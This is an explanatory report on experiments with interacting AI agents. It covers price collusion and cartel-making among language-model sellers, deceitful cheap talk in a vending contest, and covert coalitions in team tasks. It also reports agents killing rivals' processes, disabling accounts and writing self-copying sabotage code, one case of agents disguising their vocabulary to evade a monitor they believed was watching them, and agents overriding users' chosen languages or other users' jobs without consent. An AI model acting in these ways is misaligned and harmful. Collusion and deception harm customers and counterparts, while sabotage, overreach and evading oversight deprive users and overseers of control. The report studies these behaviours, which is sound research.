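The experiments used agents built on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. In each round an agent received its cost ($1 a unit), a discount factor, its previous plan, and up to 100 rounds of prices with its own sales and profits, but not the formula for demand. A slightly cheaper seller won many but not all buyers, so the competitive price for two sellers was $1.47, well above cost. The monopoly price was about $1.92. The prompt gave "patient" agents a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted ones a factor of zero. A game ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. Keppo and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

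| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Average rounds played before the game ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | $1.47 | about 0% | 159 |
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Two patient, one without the rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Two patient, one on a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| One patient, one fixed Q-learning program | $1.51 | 2% | 1,000 (no convergence) |
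| One patient, one Q-learning program still learning | $1.58 | 8% | 1,000 (no convergence) |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% | 1,000 (no convergence) |

Unequal patience and unequal data both lowered prices, as the model predicts. In one run with unequal data, the agent that couldn't directly see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60. The other agent tried $1.65, got no response and settled at $1.55, taking customers from its rival. The pair with models of different sizes took longer to converge, but its customers paid almost as much as those of two equal agents. The larger model held a steady price and the smaller one gradually moved towards it.

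Other results fit the simple theory less well. A seller with a discount factor of zero ignores future profits and should never collude, so one short-sighted agent should have brought the price down to $1.47, but the price was still 10% higher. In one run, the patient agent charged about $1.65 and the short-sighted one about $1.60. Ordinary self-interest explains part of the short-sighted agent's high price, because a seller that ignores the future would earn most by charging about $1.55 against a rival at $1.65. Charging the extra five cents reduced its profit by only about 1%, so it got little feedback that a lower price would be better.

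Three agents charged a higher price than two did, although more sellers should make collusion harder. In this market, the monopoly price rises with the number of sellers, and solving the demand equation for three sellers gives exactly $2.00, the price the agents reached. They may also have found that price more easily because it is a round number.

Collusion weakened with four sellers and failed to settle with five, and impatience doesn't explain why. For four sellers in this market, Lee calculates a profit of 0.20 a round at the monopoly price, 0.34 for a seller that undercuts to $1.50, and 0.08 under competition. Undercutting therefore gains a seller 0.14 once and loses it 0.12 in each later round, so a discount factor of about 0.54 should be enough to sustain collusion, and the agents had 0.95. Keppo and colleagues suggest that colluding was difficult because the agents were uncertain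 what so many rivals would do, which fits the defensive tone of the agents' written reasons.

The percentages for larger groups are also too low, because they all use the competitive price for two sellers. Lee puts the competitive price for four at $1.33, and the same equations give $1.37 for three and $1.31 for five. Compared with those prices, three agents overcharged by 46%, four by 23% and five by 15%. The figure for five uses the lowest of their prices in the final round, so their average overcharge was higher. The five agents never agreed on a price, but they all finished above the competitive one.

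Keppo and colleagues repeated some conditions with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, five times each. Two patient agents charged 57% above the competitive price. Unequal patience lowered the markup to 36%, and unequal data lowered it to 42%. Differences between sellers again weakened collusion, but prices were still much higher than with DeepSeek.

### Several companies' models in one market

Two studies from October 2026 examined markets where the sellers' agents differ in their model or in how their owners set them up. Lee used four sellers and the cheapest model from each of four providers, with reasoning at the lowest setting. The study tested every market where all sellers used the same model, every pairing of models with two sellers each, and the market where each seller used a different model. Each market was run 20 times for 200 rounds. The table gives profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive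 profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05.

| Models running the four sellers | Position on the profit scale | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | $1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | $2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | $1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | $2.62 | 0 of 20 |
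| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | $2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | $1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | $1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | $1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The figure for GPT is negative because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that many buyers stopped buying, not because the sellers competed. The high prices hurt both customers and sellers.

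Mixed markets as a whole were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones, and only the market with all four models was clearly less collusive. Gemini always opened at $3.00 and Claude always at $2.50, and prices then fell for about 30 rounds before these two models almost stopped changing their prices. Markets with Gemini therefore tended to settle at a higher price. With only 20 runs per market, most of the differences between particular mixtures could be due to chance. The ranking of models will also soon be out of date.

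Gemini gained little from keeping prices high. When it shared a market with DeepSeek, it charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged $1.79. The six-cent difference gave each DeepSeek seller a profit advantage of about a quarter of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. The advantage lasted because Gemini rarely cut its own price in response.

Bichler and colleagues found that the same class of model can compete or keep prices high depending on how its owner deploys it. Their market was harsher, with the cheapest seller getting every buyer. In one deployment, the agent chose a price every round after reading the full history, including its rival's prices. Two such agents kept prices so high that customers got only 15% of the gains from trade. In another, the agent received a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 rounds and returned a probability for each possible price. Two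 of these agents moved close to the competitive price, and customers got 95% of the gains.

To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market like the one Keppo's agents faced. Asking the agents for probabilities instead of a single price had little effect. Either hiding the rival's prices or replacing the full history with a summary roughly halved the price rise. This agrees with Keppo's result on unequal data.

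However, hiding prices does not reliably prevent collusion. In a single run, one agent could see its rival's prices and the other could not. The agent that could not see them inferred from its own sales that high prices were still profitable. It raised and lowered its prices along with its rival's, staying slightly below them, and earned 71% of the profit late in the game. Average prices were lower than when both agents could see each other's, but still far above the competitive level.

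### Strategy, mistakes or the prompt?

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers can also reach them by misreading demand. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers that estimate demand from their own prices and sales and ignore their rivals. In one example, a seller's average demand is 2.5 minus its own price plus 0.4 times its rival's price. With no costs, the competitive price is 1.56 and the cartel price is 2.08.

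Suppose the two prices happen to rise and fall together. When a seller raises its price by 1, its demand drops by 1, but its rival's matching increase adds back 0.4. The seller sees a drop of only 0.6 and concludes that its customers are less sensitive to price than they are. Based on that estimate, its best price is 2.08, the same price a cartel would choose, although neither seller has considered the other. Wu and Zeevi show that prices reach the competitive level if sellers keep experimenting enough. If sellers cut back their experiments too soon, prices can settle at many different levels.

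Some of the language-model results look like mistakes of this general kind. Four of Lee's 20 all-Gemini markets stayed at the opening price of $3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price of $1.92, so both would have earned more by charging less. The agents also rarely punished undercutting. After the first 30 rounds, Claude agents responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price in the next round only 18% of the time, and Gemini agents 22%. In the theory, high prices last because sellers fear retaliation, but in these markets they seem to have lasted partly because agents kept their prices where they were.

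Keppo's tests of patience are the best evidence that agents collude strategically. The same model in the same market charged $1.80 when instructed to value the future and $1.47 when it wasn't. A simple misreading of demand should have affected both prices. The model could also learn demand reasonably well, since it came within 1% of the best price as the only seller. But each game stopped after 100 rounds of similar prices, so the tests don't show how long the collusion would have lasted. Lee ran every game to its full length because a pilot had shown that prices sometimes changed later.

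Agents' written reasons are weaker evidence, because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice. In the deployment that kept prices high, Bichler's agents often wrote that undercutting would increase profit now but would make their rival lower its future prices. This is the logic of the folk theorem.

The prompt also affects the outcome. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, prices fell to about $1.04 for patient pairs, barely above cost. But agents can collude without a hint in the prompt. Lee gave the sellers some market facts and told them to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning undercutting, coordination or rivals' strategies. In the Claude markets, sellers still captured most of the monopoly gain.

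Customers pay the same whether sellers are colluding or merely mistaken, but the cause affects how long the problem is likely to last. Wu and Zeevi prove that sellers in their model earn more if they take account of their rivals' prices, and that the market then becomes competitive. Mistaken sellers therefore have a reason to improve their software, which successful colluders lack. A rival's price history can help a seller compete or collude, because it helps the seller estimate demand and also notice a price cut.

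### What agents do when they can talk

Messages between agents can show intent more directly than prices can. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games in which three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs each tried to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent warned that a price war would destroy everyone's margin and offered to coordinate which niches each would serve. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

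Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. This result is harder to judge because sellers with equal costs would also reach the same price by competing fiercely. Matching prices indicate collusion only if they are well above the competitive price, and Anthropic doesn't report how high they were.

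Vending-Bench Arena is a longer and messier contest in which several agents run vending machines at the same location. It builds on a test by the company Andon Labs, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in a recent contest on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms.

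Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Sol's promise was cheap talk, like the chair dealer's promise to ask $100. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. A member can break a cartel agreement without helping customers much, because the new price may be only slightly lower, here by a cent.

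Claude models have differed in their tendency to form cartels. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had formed one in the Arena. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors, and that it also performed worse as a business. Collusion rose again with Claude Fable 5, which was the only model to initiate price collusion in an Arena contest against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* gives the figure for Opus 4.8 as 4 of 12.

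These comparisons can't show which change in training raised or lowered the number of cartels, because the finished models differ in many ways. The instructions also put the agents under unusual pressure. For at least one model, Claude Mythos Preview, the Arena prompt included a threat to shut down agents that earned too little, according to *Andon Labs*, a summary of the model's safety report. A shop owner probably wouldn't make that threat, but might well tell an agent to beat the competition.

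In all these cases the researchers could read the messages, whereas agents could in principle also hide an agreement inside ordinary-looking text.

### Collusion inside a team

Even in a team that shares a goal, a few agents can collude to benefit themselves at the expense of the rest. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having agents schedule meetings, divide software work, and move patients and supplies between hospitals. The agents discussed a plan and then each chose its own actions. Every task had a known scoring rule, so the researchers could calculate how much each agent lost compared with its best available choice. They defined a suspected group's "coalition advantage" as the average loss of the other agents minus the average loss of the group.

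In the main test, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel alongside the public one, without suggesting that they use it against the team. They ran the test ten times with each of 19 models and compared the results with matched runs that had no private channel. A separate language model rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

The private channel raised the average rating by 0.51 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. It had no detectable effect on what the agents did. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19. Eleven of the 19 models showed some increase in advantage, about as many as expected by chance. The researchers call talk without matching action "collusion on paper".

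They then ran GPT-4.1-mini 50 times and found a significant increase in its coalition advantage. But they picked this model because it had already shown a large effect, so the result only justifies further tests. The rise in the conversation ratings should also be interpreted cautiously. In one private message from these runs, an agent claims a task that suits it and asks its partner to avoid duplicating work, which is what a good teammate should do. The private channel also gave the pair both secrecy and more room to talk, and the test can't separate their effects.

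When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, 15 of the 19 models increased their coalition advantage. Success depended heavily on the agents' roles. In the hospital task, groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies could usually gain an advantage while the team's overall score stayed about normal, so a manager who checked only that score would have missed it. Groups without that agent were less successful because they had fewer ways to affect everyone else.

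The experiment also tested ways for a colluding pair to influence the other agents. Presenting a poor choice as helpful advice worked most consistently. Claiming authority or offering a favour sometimes backfired because both colluders went for the same attractive task. A colluding pair may therefore do little damage if it coordinates badly.

### What competition law can reach

Whether a price breaks competition law depends mostly on how sellers arrived at it. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices as illegal in itself, even without proof that it raised prices. They generally allow a firm to watch a competitor's public prices and match them. European Union law also prohibits "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination than an agreement, but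 still lets firms adapt independently to their rivals.

If rival companies had sent the Arena emails, agreeing on a minimum of $2.15 would plainly have been price-fixing, even though Sol broke the agreement at once. The price-matching in Anthropic's game without messages would probably have been lawful if each company had acted alone, although customers could pay the same price in both cases. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for their own results because of its legal meaning.

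Liability is harder to determine when two agents make an agreement that their principals never requested or saw. The legal test is whether firms made an agreement, and Lee notes that scholars still dispute how to assign liability when no human intended to collude. Wu and Zeevi add that opaque software gives sellers plausible deniability and that there is little consensus on what a lawful learning algorithm should look like.

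Enforcement has made more progress where competitors share a supplier. In 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their leases and that its software used the data to recommend rents to all of them. The government could therefore cite information passing between competitors through RealPage. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data when it calculates rents, and to train its models on such data only if it is at least a year old.

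Keppo and colleagues see their experiment with unequal data as support for this approach, because prices fell when one agent lost access to its rival's price history. The match is only partial, because RealPage's data was confidential, while online shops display their prices publicly. An order against sharing confidential data would not stop agents from reading a public page.

New state laws also focus on shared software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. The law defines such an algorithm as one that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. A New York law on residential rents, in force since December 2025, treats landlords as parties to an unlawful agreement if they knowingly or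 recklessly follow recommendations from software that coordinates rents among them.

Neither law clearly covers two sellers whose agents run separately and learn to match public prices. Under the California definition, a court might have to decide whether a general-purpose language model counts as a common pricing algorithm when two rivals each give it their own instructions. It would be even harder to apply the law to sellers using models from different companies, and Lee's Gemini and Claude agents came closest to the monopoly profit in such a market.

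Liability based on conduct could also fall on the wrong seller. In Lee's mixed markets, the agent that kept its price high usually earned less than the one that priced just below it. A regulator looking for the price leader would find the seller that had gained less, while a regulator looking for the largest profit might find a seller that had always slightly undercut its rival.

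## What happens when agents have conflicting goals or share a scarce resource?

Colluding sellers share the goal of a high price, but other agents have conflicting instructions or need more of a resource than is available. Either situation can cause harm even without an attacker.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. It told three copies of one Claude model, each with its own machine, to rewrite the same Python backend (the server-side part of a service) on a fourth machine. Each copy had to use a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and nobody told the copies about each other. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model it tested.

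Every model soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing its work. The agents stopped each other's programs, then wrote software that did this automatically and could copy itself. Some disabled the others' accounts or disguised their own programs. One agent running on Claude Mythos Preview considered revoking the others' access and noted that this could harm "real colleagues", but weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the service unusable.

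Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- force, where one agent locked the others out;
- passivity, where all but one agent refused to go on;
- truce, where all three agreed on a way to end the conflict;
- unsettled, where the fight was still going after four hours.

Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. In many of the successful episodes, agents wrote apologies, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to step in.

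The 98% figure covers only how the episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force before restoring the others' access and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action sooner. Because Anthropic chose goals that could not be reconciled, the results show what happens once agents clash but can't be used to estimate how often they will.

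Agents can also come into conflict when their tasks are compatible. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the one such case that its automated monitoring had found in internal use. Copies of Mythos 5 were working on maths problems, and a fault sometimes started several of them in the same directory, where they shared files, tools and request limits. Many of them killed the others' processes and tried to protect their own with disguises and decoys. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and stopping them, so they tried to evade human oversight by disguising their vocabulary.

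### A game of chicken

The game of chicken fits Anthropic's experiment fairly well, though Anthropic doesn't analyse the experiment as a game. In the usual story, two drivers race towards each other. A driver who swerves alone loses face, and if neither swerves, both may die.

Suppose there are only two agents, and each can fight for the server or stand down. If one fights and the other stands down, the one that fights gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both stand down and let their users decide, each gets 3. If both fight, nothing works and each gets 0.

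| | B stands down | B fights |
|---|---|---|
| A stands down | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| A fights | A 4, B 1 | A 0, B 0 |

A chair dealer in a single sale does best to ask $90 whatever its rival does, but in chicken the best move depends on the other agent. An agent does better to fight if the other stands down (a payoff of 4 instead of 3) and to stand down if the other fights (1 instead of 0). The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in which one agent fights and the other stands down.

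There is also an equilibrium in which each agent randomly chooses to fight half the time. If B fights with probability p, A averages 4(1 − p) points from fighting and 3(1 − p) + p, or 3 − 2p, from standing down. These are equal when p is 1/2. In this equilibrium, the agents wreck the service in a quarter of encounters and average 2 points each.

An episode that ended by force or passivity resembles the equilibria in which one side gives way, and an unsettled episode resembles both sides fighting. A truce is harder to explain, because either agent could gain a point by fighting while the other stands down. Truces may have held because the episodes lasted four hours, so an agent that broke one could expect retaliation. Or the agents may have had different payoffs. If an agent cared enough about its colleagues' lost work to value a forced win at 2 instead of 4, it would do better to stand down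 whatever the other did. The apologies fit this second explanation, but they don't establish it.

In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel gains an advantage because the other driver has little choice but to swerve. An agent that follows its instructions literally and never considers stopping is committed in much the same way. This works against an agent willing to yield but fails badly against a copy of itself, which won't yield either. Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to a recurring inability to consider the other agents' goals.

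The comparison is limited because players in chicken know what game they are in. Anthropic's agents at first didn't know that anyone else was working on the backend, and then mistook conflicting instructions for hostility. They made peace partly by finding out what the others had been told to do.

### A truce that the users didn't choose

Two players of chicken can do better if they both follow a public coin toss. If it lands heads, A goes ahead and B gives way, and if it lands tails, they swap roles. The player who loses the toss has no reason to disobey, because giving way yields a payoff of 1 and going ahead yields 0. Each player averages 2.5, compared with 2 when they randomise separately. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

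In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents came up with a similar solution, agreeing to compare the performance of the three versions and let the fastest one win. In the episode that Anthropic describes, the Rust agent expected Rust to do well and looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others. In its reasoning, it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing a metric because it favoured Rust. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents handed over the codebase.

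This was much better than sabotage, but two of the agents had dropped their users' instructions because of a contest that no user had requested. Someone who asked for Go may have cared little about speed and chosen it because their colleagues know the language. A coin toss would at least have given each user the same chance. Anthropic's definition counts a settlement like this as a truce because every agent accepted it, so the truce rate doesn't measure how often users got an outcome they would have accepted.

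Agents that give way more easily could also be easier to draw into collusion. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, asks how readily agents will abandon their own task for one that a group assigns. Training agents to work under an orchestrator, an agent that divides up a task, may make them more willing to do so, which would make large-scale collusion more likely. Training them to hold on to their goals may make them harder to recruit, but also more likely to fight and less willing to accept correction from people. Anderson thinks researchers are far from knowing how to balance these aims.

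### Too many requests for one queue

In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents soon set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Agents that share a scarce resource can face a tragedy of the commons, in which each gains by taking more but they all share the resulting loss. Suppose ten agents share a server that can finish 100 jobs an hour. An agent that sends requests constantly gets twice the share of one that waits between requests, but handling its requests uses up capacity that could have finished five jobs.

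| Agents sending constant requests | Total jobs finished | Jobs for each constant sender | Jobs for each patient agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 95 | 17.3 | 8.6 |
| 9 | 55 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 5 | – |

The first agent to send constant requests raises its own total from 10 jobs to 17.3. The last patient agent also gains by joining in, finishing 5 jobs instead of 2.9. This is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma, because each agent does better by flooding the server whatever the others do, but when they all do it, each finishes 5 jobs instead of 10. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs its system would have accepted from patient agents, so its result shows an enormous waste of requests but not how much useful work the agents lost.

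Telling one's own agent to be considerate doesn't solve this. Reid and colleagues point out that agents that respect a shared resource quickly lose out to those that don't, like the last patient agent in the table. They also note that people have long sustained pastures and fisheries through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that rise with repeated offences. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but expects its success to depend on the agents' instructions and how readily the underlying model cooperates.

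Agents can also overuse a resource that they have a selfish reason to protect. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four language-model agents play households that generate spare electricity by day and need power at night. They share a reserve that refills under moderate use and degrades if they take too much. Each agent's only goal is to keep its own power on. It is not told to preserve the reserve, but its future supply depends on the reserve. The paper describes the result as "self-defeating over-appropriation" and classes it as a failure of coordination.

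A shared goal doesn't necessarily prevent overuse either. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes a three-hour run in which 50 agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, were put into Minecraft with the single goal of building a thriving civilisation. Within 90 seconds, the agents had cut down almost every tree within reach of their starting point. They spent the run in crowded shelters, rationing scarce food. They also invented some of the institutions that Reid and colleagues recommend, including a ration ledger, written rules and permits. This was one run in a game, but it used a different company's model and produced a similar rush.

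### Agents that hold back or overrule each other

Agents can also waste a shared resource by using too little of it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one of the paper's four environments, 4 to 16 researchers each wanted an agent to run jobs overnight on a shared budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens but the budget was 100 million. The agents had to infer from their users' descriptions which jobs mattered most. The table gives the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best possible plan.

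| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that could not | 7% | 2% |

The larger teams often stalled. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams also faced different scenarios, which could explain part of the drop.

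The agents that did act differed in how often they interfered with each other's work. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank another user's job without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually produced more value than other episodes of the same scenario, so judging agents only by total output would favour those that overruled their peers. A Claude model judged whether the owners had consented, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's.

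Paliskara and colleagues added a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, to find out why teams did worse. Scores rose at every team size. When they also told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. This suggests that no agent in the leaderless teams took responsibility for deciding whose job should wait.

Appointing a leader does not always help. When Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game, the games were bad whether or not the prompt made one agent the chief executive. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of conflicting changes to the code and abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided these conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files, so they hardly worked together. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents shared files extensively and still got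 most of their changes accepted.

Some behaviour that looked selfish was caused by bad timing. In another of Paliskara's environments, users' agents arranged a shared food order or booking, and one user made a special request, such as having only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In nearly all the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that completed the purchase or reservation. But that agent had the message in view in only 47% to 67% of these runs, depending on the model. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 45% when they reran the cases unchanged. Timing doesn't explain all of the behaviour, though. In 65% to 77% of team runs, at least one agent changed the order or booking against another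 user's request.

The coordinator also had the advantage of seeing every user's request, which separate agents can't always do. People with competing interests may not want to share an agent, and agents that meet by chance have no leader.

### When copies choose alike

The agents that flooded the queue all had much the same idea at the same time. Anthropic found this similarity even where agents had a huge range of options. When 30 copies of a model started work on a game together, 18 gave the same name to their branch (a separate line of changes to the code). In another group, which was asked to build something impressive, more than half the agents chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies settled on the same strategy and all defected at once, which lowered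 everyone's score.

Copies that fail together can overload a system as well as defeat an agreement procedure. Suppose 1,000 agents share a service that can handle 30 of them at a time, and each day each agent has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to connect at noon. If they decide independently, about 10 will connect on a typical day, and the number will almost never exceed 30. If they always decide alike, all 1,000 will connect on about one day in 100. Each agent's error rate is 1% in both cases, so testing agents one at a time would not reveal the difference.

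Anderson applies the same reasoning to harmful behaviour. Many agents at one company may work in the same codebase or read the same website. Something there that leads one agent to misbehave may affect the others in the same way, so a single event can do far more damage than anyone expected. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring agents with different models from the ones they run on, ideally from a different family.

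Their similarity may also have helped the Mythos 5 agents make peace. In the game of chicken above, two copies that always make the same choice either both fight and get 0 points each, or both stand down and get 3 each. If one Mythos 5 agent was inclined to stop, the other two probably were too. An agent built on another company's model might have kept fighting.

Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than its copies of Claude did, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. That should make a sudden rush on a shared resource less likely, but it could make conflicts harder to settle fairly. In Paliskara's tests, Opus 5 agents never took over another user's job, while GPT and Qwen agents often did. Each team ran on a single model, but if these habits carried over to a mixed team, the users with Opus 5 agents might regularly lose out. In the game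 of chicken, an agent that always stands down gets 1 point against an agent that always fights, which gets 4.

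## How easily can one agent deceive or exploit another?

An agent that always stands down can lose out even if nobody lies to it. Lying adds another risk, because agents have to act on what others tell them. The office manager's agent can read a dealer's delivery promise but can't visit the warehouse to check it. If the promise is false, by next month the agent may have no record of it and the dealer may be trading under a new name. Reputations, courts and colleagues who remember past lies discourage people from lying. Anthropic points out that agents don't yet have an equivalent.

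### One liar among four scouts

Anthropic tested whether Claude models can work out which of their sources is lying. In each episode, a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a simulated world it couldn't observe. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, such as the speed of a route. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the liar would eventually contradict an honest scout.

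Anthropic compared the listener with two simple rules. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, even when they conflict. "Learn who lies" permanently ignores a scout once its reports have contradicted those of two others. Suppose two scouts report a speed of 60 on a road and the liar reports 15. The first rule gives an estimate of 45, while the second ignores the liar and gives 60.

As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models' routing decisions fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Newer models generally came closer to the score of a listener that knew from the start which scout was lying. But the liar was a script that couldn't adapt. A cleverer one could lie only about things no other scout could see.

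### A fact that only one agent knows

In a second test, Anthropic gave groups of four agents a problem that social psychologists call a hidden profile. The agents discuss two options, such as two properties to buy, and then vote on which to choose. The facts all four agents know favour the wrong option, but individual agents also hold facts that should settle the choice in favour of the right one.

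Anthropic ran 400 episodes with each model. The right option won a majority in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5, but in 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time. A majority takes three of the four votes, so agents that voted by coin toss would have chosen the right option 31% of the time. Some groups did worse than that because the shared facts favored the wrong option.

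*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) reports a similar gap in 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Across 65 tasks, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. In one task, four agents had to choose between a hill, a town reached by a tunnel and a city reached by a bridge. To rule out the bridge, they had to combine two facts known to different agents: the river was just below the bridge, and a dam upstream was about to release water.

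People also find these problems hard. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which human groups spent much more of their discussion on facts they all knew than on facts only one member knew. Li and colleagues gave three of their tasks to both people and GPT-4.1 agents.

| Share choosing correctly | People | GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, facts divided | 12.5% | 0.8% |
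| After discussion, facts divided | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| With all the facts from the start | 60.4% | 73.3% |

More suspicion would help in the scout test but could do harm in the hidden-profile test. An agent that ignores every report nobody else confirms will ignore most of the liar's reports, but also the one fact that should have decided the vote. Anthropic concludes that making agents more or less sceptical across the board would fix one problem and worsen the other.

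A more careful rule would have agents reject claims that others contradict but keep claims that others merely can't confirm. The lying scout's reports conflicted with what other scouts had seen, while the fact about the dam conflicted only with the group's preferred choice. The rule stops working if the liar makes only claims that nobody else can check. The listener then has to consider what the speaker would gain from being believed, as with any cheap talk.

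Li and colleagues found that groups of agents failed at hidden profiles mainly because they didn't ask what the others knew and settled early on the choice that the shared facts favoured. The agents used a fact well once someone had disclosed it, so too much suspicion is probably not the main reason for the failures. A simple set of rules for sharing information improved the results substantially across model families.

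### Paying for checks that don't help

An agent can sometimes spend resources to check a claim instead of deciding whether to believe it. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested whether models check claims when doing so is worthwhile. In each of 324 scenarios, a model made three consecutive decisions about an imperfect partner, such as whether to rely on the partner's work, check it, help the partner or take over. The prompt stated how the partner behaved and what each action cost, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at every step.

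A check is worth buying only if its result could change a later decision and the expected saving is larger than the fee. In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a check that cost 0.30 and reduced expected losses by only 0.046. The exception, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the best choice at all three steps in 97% of scenarios, compared with 57% to 82% for the other models.

In 32 scenarios the best first move was not to check, but Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a check in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The seven models bought 108 unnecessary checks, 61 of which would have been useless even if free. Models also chose more protection than they needed. Gemini and Sonnet responded to evidence about a partner but were too cautious whether it had succeeded or failed. After a success they picked a contract that would have suited a partner that had failed, and after a failure they picked an even safer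 one.

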